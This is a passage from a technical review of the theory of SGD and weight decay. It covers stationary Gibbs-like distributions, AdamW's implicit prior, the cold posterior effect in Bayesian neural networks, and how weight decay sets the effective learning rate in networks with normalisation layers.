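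### Which minimum SGD prefers in the long run

The quadratic theory covers only one basin. The convergence theorem of Raginsky and colleagues cannot be used to compare basins by setting $\beta \propto 1/\eta$, because mixing slows exponentially in $\beta$ while the discretisation error builds up. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory of large deviations, which estimates the probabilities of rare events such as a long run of steps uphill, and does not rely on the continuous-time process.

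Every path from one basin to another has a cost, which measures how unlikely the gradient noise needed to follow it is. An energy $E_i$ for each connected set of critical points then comes from the cheapest routes leading to it from all the others. Azizian and colleagues prove that for small $\eta$ the long-run probability of being near set $i$ is

$$\mu_i \;\propto\; e^{-E_i/\eta},$$

up to an error in the exponent that is small compared with $1/\eta$. SGD spends all but an exponentially small share of its time near critical points, and every saddle point loses out to some minimum. If the gradient noise is Gaussian with variance $c/B$ for every weight, $E_i$ is $2B/c$ times the penalised loss at that minimum. That is the Gibbs distribution with the temperature $\eta c/(2B)$ found above. The theorem is too coarse to register the volume of a basin, so it can't test the advantage that the Gibbs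 distribution gives to flat minima.

With other noise, the minimum with the lowest energy need not be the one with the lowest loss. Solutions A and B again have losses 0.10 and 0.11, with a barrier at 0.12, but the noise variance is now $s_A^2$ around A and $s_B^2$ around B. The energy barrier is $0.04/s_A^2$ for leaving A and $0.02/s_B^2$ for leaving B, and SGD ends up in the solution with the higher energy barrier. If the noise variance around A is more than twice that around B, SGD ends up in B, although B has the higher loss. If the noise is weaker where the loss is lower, as it tends to be in deep networks, SGD favours A more strongly than it would with equal noise around both solutions.

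Azizian and colleagues give training with an L2 penalty as an example that fits their framework. The penalty makes the objective grow at infinity, as their proof requires, even when the loss itself is bounded. They also need some noise in every direction, which minibatch sampling doesn't provide in an overparameterised network. Barbieri and colleagues prove that a stationary distribution exists even without noise in every direction, provided that the gradient pulls inwards far from the origin and the noise is bounded and varies smoothly. Weight decay supplies the inward pull when the loss is Lipschitz. The theorem doesn't show that the stationary distribution is unique or that training converges to it.

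### Finite steps and short runs

Keeping the correction dropped in the quadratic calculation multiplies the variance of SGD by

$$\frac{1}{1-\eta(h+\gamma)/2}.$$

In the example above, with $\eta = 0.01$ and curvature 1, the finite step size adds 0.5% to the variance. The variance is twice the continuous-time value when $\eta(h+\gamma) = 1$, ten times that value at 1.8, and infinite at 2, so the continuous-time approximation fails first in the steepest directions. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the full covariance for finite steps and find that the fluctuations are distorted in shape and much larger than continuous-time theory predicts. Ziyin and colleagues find a further increase at small batch sizes, because in regression the scatter of the weights adds to the gradient noise.

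The Gaussian picture is accurate for small steps if the loss is strongly convex. Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, proves that SGD's stationary distribution, after rescaling by $\sqrt\eta$, lies within an average displacement of order $\sqrt\eta$ of a Gaussian. The proof allows successive gradient errors to depend on each other. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) shows that the scaling changes at minima flatter than a quadratic, where it depends on a local exponent that describes the shape of the minimum. For instance, if the loss rises like $|u|^4$ and the noise is constant, the typical distance from the minimum shrinks like $\eta^{1/4}$ instead of $\eta^{1/2}$.

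Training runs also stop long before these limits apply. Barbieri and colleagues divide SGD into an early phase, in which the weights concentrate around the nearest local minimum, and a much later one, in which noise lets them escape. Kunin and colleagues trained five standard image classifiers for ten more passes through the data after they had converged. Accuracy had stopped improving, but the squared distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) also uses $\eta/B$ as an effective temperature but treats training as a non-equilibrium process, since the weights start random and gradually acquire structure.

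### Adaptive optimisers and decoupled weight decay

Large language models are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it, which changes the role of weight decay again. Adam scales each weight's gradient by roughly one over that gradient's typical size. These factors form a diagonal matrix $P$. With an L2 penalty, $P$ also scales the penalty's gradient, so the step is $-\eta P(g+\gamma\theta)$. In Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, $P$ does not scale the decay, so the step is $-\eta Pg - \eta\gamma\theta$.

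To find the potential for AdamW, treat $P$ as constant and take $P$ out of both terms:

$$-P\nabla L_S(\theta) - \gamma\theta = -P\,\nabla\Big(L_S(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\theta^\top P^{-1}\theta\Big).$$

Now suppose that the noise matches, meaning that its covariance per unit of time is $2P/\beta$. Both terms of the probability flux then contain the same factor $P$, so setting the flux to zero gives

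$$p_\infty(\theta) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta L_S(\theta)}\,e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^\top P^{-1}\theta}.$$

Decoupled decay is still a quadratic confining potential, but each weight's term is multiplied by $P_i^{-1}$. The prior variance for weight $i$ is therefore $P_i/\lambda$, which makes the prior tighter for weights with larger gradients. An L2 penalty inside Adam would instead give every weight a Gaussian factor with variance $1/\lambda$, whatever $P$ is. With $\beta = 50{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the L2 prior has a standard deviation of 0.045. Under AdamW, the standard deviation is 0.45 for a weight with a typical gradient of 0.01 and 4.5 for one with a typical gradient of 0.0001. Loshchilov and Hutter had already noted that, for a fixed preconditioner, decoupled decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty rescaled for each weight.

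Adam's noise doesn't match its preconditioner $P$ in the way a Gibbs distribution requires. Preconditioned minibatch noise has covariance $\eta PCP/B$ per unit of time, which equals the required $2P/\beta$ only if $P$ is proportional to $C^{-1}$. Mandt and colleagues show that this choice, with the right constant, makes SGD sample exactly from the posterior. Adam uses something closer to $C^{-1/2}$, because it divides by the size of the gradient rather than its square. If $C$ is diagonal with entries $c_i$, the temperature of weight $i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{c_i}$ under Adam and to $c_i$ under SGD, so Adam makes the temperatures more even but not equal.

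It also stops flat directions from collapsing. Near a minimum, where gradients are mostly noise, Adam rescales that noise to roughly unit size for every weight, however small the gradients are. A weight that the loss barely affects then receives random steps of size about $\eta$ while AdamW shrinks it by a fraction $\eta\gamma$ per step, and its variance settles at

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2\eta\gamma} = \frac{\eta}{2\gamma}.$$

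With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the standard deviation reaches about 0.22 after a few hundred thousand steps. In this respect AdamW resembles the Gibbs distribution more than SGD does, although the spread depends on the learning rate, not the batch size. The calculation holds only for weights whose gradients stay well above the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator. It also treats $P$ as constant, but in real training $P$ changes with the weights, which adds a further drift.

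## How well do networks drawn from this distribution predict?

Ordinary SGD doesn't sample from the Gibbs distribution, but algorithms designed to do so can sample from it approximately, which lets researchers test how well the sampled networks predict. The most studied case is $\beta = N$, where the Gibbs distribution is a Bayesian posterior and there is a theoretical reason to expect good predictions.

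### The Bayesian reading of weight decay

Suppose the network gives a probability $p(y\,|\,x,\theta)$ to each possible label, and the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. For classifiers this is the cross-entropy loss. At $\beta = N$ the Gibbs density becomes

$$e^{-N L_S(\theta)}\,e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2} = \prod_{i=1}^N p(y_i\,|\,x_i,\theta)\;\cdot\;e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2}.$$

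The product is the likelihood of the labels and the Gaussian factor is the prior, so by Bayes' rule the distribution is the posterior over weights. Training with weight decay $\gamma$ then amounts to assuming a prior variance of $1/(N\gamma)$ for each weight. With 50,000 images, $\gamma = 0.00002$ gives a prior standard deviation of 1, and the $\gamma = 0.005$ that D'Angelo and colleagues used for an image classifier gives 0.06.

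A Bayesian predicts by averaging the probabilities from many drawn networks, whereas the PAC-Bayes bounds concern the average error of single draws. The log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the draws. If one network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their log losses average 1.20, but the averaged probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. If the prior and the likelihood are right, no other way of using the data predicts better on average.

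### Two ways to cool a posterior

The literature measures noise by the temperature $T = N/\beta$, so $T = 1$ is the Bayesian posterior and anything lower is a "cold" one. Cooling everything raises the whole posterior to the power $1/T$, which also narrows the Gaussian factor. Cooling only the data term leaves the Gaussian factor alone. These are the fixed-$\gamma$ and fixed-$\lambda$ conventions again. For 50,000 images and a prior variance of 1 they give:

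| Temperature | $\beta$ | Everything cooled: prior spread | Everything cooled: decay coefficient | Data term cooled: prior spread | Data term cooled: decay coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 500,000 | 0.32 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| 0.01 | 5 million | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.0000002 |

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that, for a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole distribution and cooling only the data term are interchangeable if one also searches over prior variances. This is because cooling everything to temperature $T$ with prior variance $v$ gives the same distribution as cooling only the data term to $T$ with prior variance $Tv$. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have seen better predictions from both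 kinds of cooling.

Cooling the loss and the weight penalty together towards $T = 0$ leaves only minima of the penalised loss, so a posterior cooled this way lies between the Bayesian posterior and a collection of ordinarily trained networks.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested the Bayesian posterior on two tasks. They classified CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, and judged the sentiment of IMDB film reviews with a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. They set the prior variance to 1 and cooled the whole posterior, including the prior. They sampled with Langevin dynamics, using momentum and minibatches. For CIFAR-10 they ran the sampler for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 networks saved along the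 way.

At $T = 1$ the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD, which reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10. Below $T = 0.1$ they were clearly better, and they stayed better down to $T = 0.0001$. On the film reviews the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. They also found signs of it in earlier papers, some of which had used a temperature below 1 by mistake.

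The effect is awkward for Bayesian theory because $T = 0.1$ treats the dataset as if it contained ten copies of every example. A cooled classifier likelihood also isn't a probability distribution over labels. If a network gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, the cooled values at $T = 0.1$ are $0.5^{10}$ each, which sum to about 0.002 instead of 1.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 processors

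Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled the posterior as accurately as they could, regardless of the computation required. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with full gradients on 512 Google TPU chips. Their CIFAR-10 network was nearly the same as that of Wenzel and colleagues, with a normalisation layer that treats each image separately and a smooth activation. They trained it on 40,960 images without the usual data augmentation (random shifts and mirroring). The prior variance was 1/5, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.00012. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes of SGD through the training data.

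The results below are for $T = 1$, except those for SGD and the ensemble. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with blur, noise and other corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

On clean images, the Bayesian posterior beat SGD without cooling. For the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues also compared a range of temperatures, cooling the whole posterior. $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss, and lower temperatures improved only calibration, and only slightly.

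They couldn't show that the sampler had converged. Some weights had very different distributions in separate runs, so the runs had not mixed in weight space. The predictions agreed much better across runs. By a standard diagnostic that compares variation between runs with variation within them, 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 showed little sign of poor mixing. A sampler may therefore find most of the variety in predictions without crossing the barriers that make mixing times so long in theory.

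### Augmented images

Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without data augmentation, and the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 disappeared. Noci and colleagues confirmed this and found the same on SVHN.

The likely mechanism is that augmentation shows the network many versions of each image, but the likelihood counts the image only once. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, explain that this softens the likelihood, so the network underfits. In their experiments with augmentation, a ResNet-20 at $T = 1$ reached only 88% accuracy on its own training images. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), which cools only the data term, describes the result as underconfidence about the labels and attributes the cold posterior effect largely to augmentation.

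Data augmentation can't fully explain the cold posterior effect. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues still saw the effect after building likelihoods that handle augmentation properly (*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, 2021), and Wenzel and colleagues saw it in a film-review experiment that used no augmentation.

Turning augmentation off is not a practical remedy either. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without augmentation reached 89.6% accuracy, lower than the 92.2% that Wenzel and colleagues got from one SGD network with augmentation, although their network was also trained on about 9,000 more images.

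### Curated labels

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) develops a second explanation, based on how people build benchmark datasets. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if $S$ people independently give it the same label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, three people all say "cat" with probability $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$. In general, a label to which the model gives probability $p$ has likelihood $p^S$, which is the same as cooling the data term alone to about $T = 1/S$.

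In the linear regression example, $\beta = N$ likewise overstates the label noise, and the correct temperature is $T = 0.25$. Cooling improves a posterior that assumes too much label noise, even when the sampling is exact.

It is doubtful that this matters for real image datasets. Noci and colleagues observe that CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, yet neither shows the effect without data augmentation. They also simulated curation, using copies of a trained network as labellers. The effect appeared when they curated both the training and test sets, but not when they curated only the training set.

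### Other priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior was hurting predictions. When they drew ResNet-20 weights from it, a typical network assigned nearly every image to the same few classes. In fully connected networks, the temperature that gave the best predictions fell as they added layers or units, as one would expect if a bad prior matters more when there are more weights.

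Noci and colleagues varied the amount of data, because the likelihood term grows with the number of examples and the prior doesn't. Without augmentation, the cold posterior effect on SVHN was absent with the full dataset, but it appeared on random subsets and was stronger on smaller ones. If curation were the cause, the best temperature would be the same at every size, so this is good evidence that the prior contributes. But they cooled the likelihood and the prior together, so the gain could come from less noise or from a narrower Gaussian prior.

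*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) replaces the Gaussian prior with priors modelled on the weights of networks trained by SGD. According to Noci and colleagues' summary, heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, improved the predictions of fully connected networks and weakened the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors could remove the effect but improved predictions less. Priors that correlate neighbouring weights helped convolutional networks more but left the effect in place.

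Other comparisons found smaller differences. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried four priors with seven approximate methods on three image datasets, without augmentation and with every posterior cooled. The choice of prior hardly mattered, but they kept the scale of each prior fixed, so the result is weak evidence about priors designed for a particular architecture.

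The prior that came closest to replacing cooling acts on predictions instead of weights. Marek and colleagues added a term that favours confident predictions on the training images, whatever the class. With augmentation and $T = 1$, it raised test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to that of a cold posterior. But it is harder to use than cooling. Strong versions worked only when started from a network that already fitted all its training data, not from a random one, and the test log loss needed about 200 samples to settle, compared with 20 for a cold posterior.

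### Sampling errors and larger networks

Wenzel and colleagues took care to rule out a faulty sampler. They checked it using the identity $\mathbb{E}[\theta\cdot\nabla U] = d/\beta$ for individual weights, and compared it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks, using data generated from the prior. Both methods predicted best at $T = 1$. Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 didn't remove the effect.

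Cheng and colleagues found a strong cold posterior effect when they used a cruder approximation to the posterior, a Gaussian with independent weights. The effect was much weaker when they trained a group of networks that repel one another. A likely reason is that independent-weight Gaussians exaggerate the spread of predictions, which cooling then corrects. The independent-weight methods also predicted worst at every temperature.

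Samplers now work on much larger networks. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that sampling has become competitive with ordinary optimisation, and collects results from several papers. The table gives the log loss on test data, where lower is better.

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Log loss of the comparison | Log loss of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 0.30 (ensemble) | 0.26 |
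| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | 0.99 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | 0.56 (averaged SGD weights) | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model, fine-tuning | 218 million | 4.20 (SGD) | 4.40 |

Sampling mostly improves the quality of the predicted probabilities. Accuracy rose by one point for the ResNet-18 and not at all for the transformer. The sampled language model had a higher loss on English text but detected unfamiliar inputs better.

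These results are weaker evidence about the Gibbs distribution than they look. The first two rows come from the sampler in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), which relies on minibatch noise alone and is still biased. The third uses the method from *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024), which adds a second quadratic term to the objective, centred on weights that SGD has already found, with a standard deviation of 0.14 per weight. Like weight decay, this term is a confining potential, but it keeps the weights near a good solution instead of near zero. In that paper's tests on other image datasets, samplers aimed at the whole posterior did worse.

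Researchers still disagree about how much of the cold posterior effect remains to be explained. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of it to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and defend the plain Gaussian prior. Noci and colleagues produced the effect with any one of augmentation, simulated curation or small samples alone, and so expect no single fix. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a common condition, that the effect occurs only if the posterior at $T = 1$ underfits. The effect also occurs outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures were associated with better play when Bayesian networks learned simple video games by trial and error.

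### The quadratic term and the noise level

Cooling the whole posterior both sharpens the likelihood and narrows the Gaussian prior, but other experiments can separate these effects. Cooling a prior of standard deviation 1 to $T = 0.01$ gives the same Gaussian factor as an uncooled prior of standard deviation 0.1. If the narrower Gaussian explained the improvement, narrowing the prior at $T = 1$ should help as much.

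On CIFAR-10, changing the width of the Gaussian prior does not remove the cold posterior effect, in which networks predict better at temperatures below 1. Wenzel and colleagues found the effect at every prior variance they tried, including 0.01, which corresponds to the weight decay of 0.002 in their SGD baseline. At a variance of 0.001, predictions were poor at all temperatures. Marek and colleagues combined 15 prior scales with 16 temperatures. At $T = 1$, the networks had low confidence in their training labels at every scale, while cold posteriors could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from the prior predicted at chance level. Both experiments used data augmentation, and in that setting the temperature clearly matters more than the width of the prior.

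The results on film reviews are less clear. Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1 and needed cooling, while Izmailov and colleagues used 1/40 and did not. Cooling both the likelihood and the prior to $T = 0.025$ reduces a prior variance of 1 to 1/40, and that temperature is within the range that worked best for Wenzel and colleagues. Some of their gain from cooling may therefore have come from stronger confinement, although the two groups also used different samplers.

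Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances worked well without data augmentation, though too small a variance hurt predictions more than too large a one. This is probably partly because the image networks contain normalisation layers. If the length of a weight vector doesn't affect the output, the loss depends only on its direction and the Gaussian factor only on its length. The Gibbs distribution then has the same distribution of directions for every $\lambda$, so weight decay can't change what those weights compute at stationarity.

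The Gaussian factor may matter most on unfamiliar inputs. In the CIFAR-10-C results above, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo lost its lead and fell well behind SGLD and the ensemble. Clean photographs contain little fine speckle, for instance, so the training data barely constrain how a filter responds to it. Under the Gibbs distribution, that response keeps the random spread of the prior, which has a standard deviation of 0.45 per weight here, and this would affect predictions on noisy images. SGD with weight decay shrinks the same weights towards zero. Izmailov and colleagues found that lower temperatures made predictions much more robust to image noise. If the spread of the prior causes the failure on noisy images, cooling only the data term should help much less than cooling both the data term and the prior.

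## What does weight decay do in a network with normalisation layers?

Many of the networks in the experiments described so far contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. In such a network, multiplying a layer's weights by ten usually leaves the layer's output unchanged, so weight decay can't simplify the function by shrinking those weights. Decay still affects training, because the length of a weight vector determines how far each training step turns it.

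### Why the size of the weights stops mattering

A unit computes the weighted sum $x\cdot\theta$ of its inputs. Batch normalisation takes this sum for every example in the minibatch, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and offset. If $\theta$ doubles, the sums, their mean and their standard deviation all double, so the normalised value stays the same. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) noted that weight normalisation, which divides by the length of the weight vector, has the same property. Layer normalisation, which uses the mean and standard deviation over all units in a layer, also has it, but only if all the layer's weights grow by the same factor.

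A network is scale-invariant if $L_S(c\theta) = L_S(\theta)$ for every $c > 0$. The loss is then constant along any ray from the origin, so its gradient is perpendicular to the weights:

$$\theta\cdot\nabla L_S(\theta) = 0, \qquad \nabla L_S(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L_S(\theta).$$

The second equation holds because a step of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one. Curvature falls even faster, as $1/c^2$.

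With normalisation layers, the penalised loss has no minimum. Li, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, point out that shrinking the weights lowers the penalty without changing the loss, so the penalised loss keeps falling towards the origin, where the network's output is undefined. Dissipativity holds trivially, since $\theta\cdot\nabla U = \gamma\|\theta\|^2$, but the curvature is unbounded near the origin, which violates the smoothness condition in the convergence theorems of Raginsky and colleagues.

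### Length and direction under the Gibbs distribution

Write $\theta = r\omega$, where $r$ is the length of the weight vector and $\omega$ its direction, a point on the unit sphere. A thin shell of radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{d-1}$, so the Gibbs density becomes

$$p_\infty(r,\omega) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta L_S(\omega)} \;\cdot\; r^{d-1}e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2}.$$

The first factor depends only on the direction, which determines the network's function, and the second only on the length. The distribution over functions at a given $\beta$ is therefore the same for every positive $\gamma$, as noted for the Bayesian image networks.

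The length has the same distribution as under the prior and is close to $\sqrt{d/\lambda}$, which is 447 for a million weights at $\lambda = 5$, as found earlier. With $\gamma = 0$ the length factor grows without limit, so the weights have no stationary distribution. The direction factor would still be a proper distribution because the sphere has a finite area.

Decay also sets the speed of mixing. Since the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, the loss has no influence on their length. Noise pushes the weights outwards, decay pulls them back, and the average of $r^2$ approaches $d/\lambda$ at the rate $2\gamma$. The direction meanwhile follows

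$$d\omega_t = -\frac{1}{r^2}\nabla L_S(\omega_t)\,dt + \frac{1}{r}\sqrt{2/\beta}\;dw_t,$$

with the noise restricted to the sphere. The drift and the variance of the noise both contain $1/r^2$, so a longer vector turns more slowly but settles into the same distribution.

Weight decay can make the direction of the weights mix much faster. For a million weights with $\eta = 0.01$, $\beta = 50{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$, a direction that the loss doesn't constrain loses its correlation with its starting point over about $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps, or a million. Without decay, $r^2$ keeps growing in proportion to time, so the direction turns more and more slowly. If both runs start with weight vectors of the same length, mixing that takes 5 million steps with decay takes 11 billion without it.

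The guarantees on test error also change. The length has the same distribution under the prior and the Gibbs distribution, so only the direction contributes to the KL divergence between them, which no longer depends on $\gamma$. The bound of Harel and colleagues required the decay to match the initial weights, but their second-law argument also works for the direction alone. Any zero-centred Gaussian initialisation with equal variances gives uniformly distributed directions, as the prior does. For a fully scale-invariant network, the bound therefore holds with any decay coefficient, including zero.

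### The balance of decay and gradient steps under SGD

The strength of the noise in Langevin dynamics doesn't depend on the norm of the weights. But minibatch noise comes from gradients, which shrink as the weights grow, so $\gamma$ affects which functions SGD finds.

Let $G^2$ be the mean squared length of a minibatch gradient when the weights have length one. At length $r$ it is $G^2/r^2$. Each minibatch gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the average squared length after one step:

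$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_{k+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\gamma)^2 r^2 + \frac{\eta^2G^2}{r^2}.$$

Gradient steps always lengthen the weights and decay always shortens them. For small $\eta\gamma$ the two effects balance when

$$r^4 = \frac{\eta\,G^2}{2\gamma}.$$

What matters for the function is how fast the direction changes. A step of SGD moves the direction as if the weights had length one and the learning rate were $\eta/r^2$, the effective learning rate. At the balance point it equals

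$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{r^2} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\gamma}}{G},$$

and each step turns the weights by an angle of about $\eta_{\text{eff}}G = \sqrt{2\eta\gamma}$ radians. Stronger decay therefore makes training more agitated, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a penalty. The table takes $G = 10$.

| Learning rate | Decay coefficient | Length of the weights | Effective learning rate | Angle per step | Steps for the length to settle, $1/(4\eta\gamma)$ |
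|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.57° | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 5.6 | 0.0032 | 1.8° | 500 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.57° | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0, after a million steps | 38 | 0.00007 | 0.04° | never |

The weights in the first and third rows have different lengths but the same product $\eta\gamma$, and their directions move in the same way. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call $\eta\gamma$ the intrinsic learning rate. The effects of the initial learning rate and the initial length fade over the number of steps in the last column.

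If the noise at unit length has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction along the sphere, the stationary density of the direction is proportional to $e^{-L_S(\omega)/T}$ with $T = \eta_{\text{eff}}\sigma^2/2$. At the balance point, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\gamma\sigma^2}{2(d-1)}}.$$

So SGD with weight decay has a Gibbs distribution here too, but its temperature depends on $\gamma$. Quadrupling $\gamma$ doubles the temperature, so the distribution over functions puts more weight on solutions with a higher loss.

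Real networks follow the formula for the length much better than the one for the density. The same paper trains a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, modified to be fully scale-invariant, on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many settings. The final length closely matched the fourth-root law except at large $\eta$ and $\gamma$, where the full-batch gradient also lengthens the weights, an effect the formula leaves out. The noise level $\sigma^2$ was not constant and varied mainly with $\eta\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the measured temperature even fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.3. The noise was also uneven across directions, as in other networks, so the potential in the exponent is not exactly the training loss.

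### Experiments that swap decay for something else

The first tests of this account were sweeps over learning rates and decay coefficients. Van Laarhoven trained a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. Where training had time to converge, the length of the first layer's weights roughly matched the predicted fourth root of $\eta/\gamma$. The test error was roughly constant along lines of constant effective learning rate, and the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\gamma$. (His paper gives the effective rate at the balance point as $\sqrt{\eta/\gamma}$, but his formula for the length implies $\sqrt{\eta\gamma}$, which also fits his experiment.) When he reset the weights to length one after every step, the decay coefficient had almost no effect, except at very large values.

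Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested this more directly on a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100. Without decay, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold within 50 passes through the data. They then trained another network without decay, but after each pass they rescaled the weights of every normalised layer to the length they had at the same point in the run with decay. Rescaling doesn't alter the network's predictions, yet it removed almost all of the difference in test accuracy between training with and without decay. They argue that a higher effective learning rate increases gradient noise, which they take to be the real regulariser. The experiment shows that decay works through the effective learning rate in this network, but it doesn't test why a higher rate generalises better.

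The balance also equalises the layers. Each normalised layer has its own $G$, and at the balance point the ratio of its gradient to its weights is

$$\frac{G/r}{r} = \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{\eta}},$$

from which $G$ has dropped out. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) makes this point and adds that one global learning rate can then serve all normalised layers. The ratio also rises as $\eta$ falls, so a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards zero makes gradients grow relative to the weights late in training.

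### Adam and language models

Because Adam rescales its gradients, its steps don't shrink as the weights grow. For AdamW the balance gives $r^2 = d\eta/(2\gamma)$, or $\eta/(2\gamma)$ per weight, which is the variance found earlier for nearly flat directions. The angle per step is again about $\sqrt{2\eta\gamma}$. With an L2 penalty inside Adam, the length instead scales as the cube root of $\eta/\gamma$, so keeping the angle per step fixed requires holding $\eta^2\gamma$ fixed. Consistent with this, the best learning rate in van Laarhoven's sweeps with Adam scaled as $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

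The length settles even without a network. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* simulates a vector that receives random steps and shrinks by a small fraction each time. With a constant learning rate, it settles at the predicted length. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly to near zero, the vector shortens towards the end, as the weights of real networks do.

*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) shows that this matters for large language models. Developers often tune the learning rate on a narrow network and carry it over to a wider one. A popular recipe, μP, divides Adam's learning rate by the ratio of the widths. In Kosson and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA networks, this worked well only if they also multiplied $\gamma$ by the same ratio, which keeps $\eta\gamma$ fixed. With $\gamma$ unchanged,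 the wider network's weights turned by a smaller angle per step for most of training, and its internal signals changed too slowly. μP assumes that wider networks need smaller relative updates, but they found that this holds only briefly at the start of training. They describe weight decay as mainly a second learning-rate setting.

### Mixing in function space

The theory of mixing in weight space predicted waiting times exponential in $\beta$, far longer than any real training run. Li, Lyu and Arora agree that the weights don't mix. In their experiments, the distance between a network's weights at two times in the same run kept growing with the interval, even after thousands of passes through the data. But the training and test errors stopped changing soon after the length of the weights settled. This led them to propose the fast equilibrium conjecture, which states that the distribution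 of the network's output on any given input stops depending on the starting weights within a number of steps of order $1/(\eta\gamma)$, except for pathological starts such as a network whose units are all inactive.

Their cleanest evidence comes from a small convolutional network on MNIST, which they trained 500 times under each of three schedules. One schedule kept $\eta$ and $\gamma$ constant, another started with a learning rate four times higher and halved it twice, and the third did the same with the decay. From pass 81 on, all three had the same $\eta\gamma$, and their average training and test errors coincided, even after a final phase with a small learning rate and no decay. In a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate tenfold and raised the decay tenfold, which leaves $\eta\gamma$ unchanged but disturbs the effective rate. The number of steps to recover was nearly proportional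 to $1/(\eta\gamma)$.

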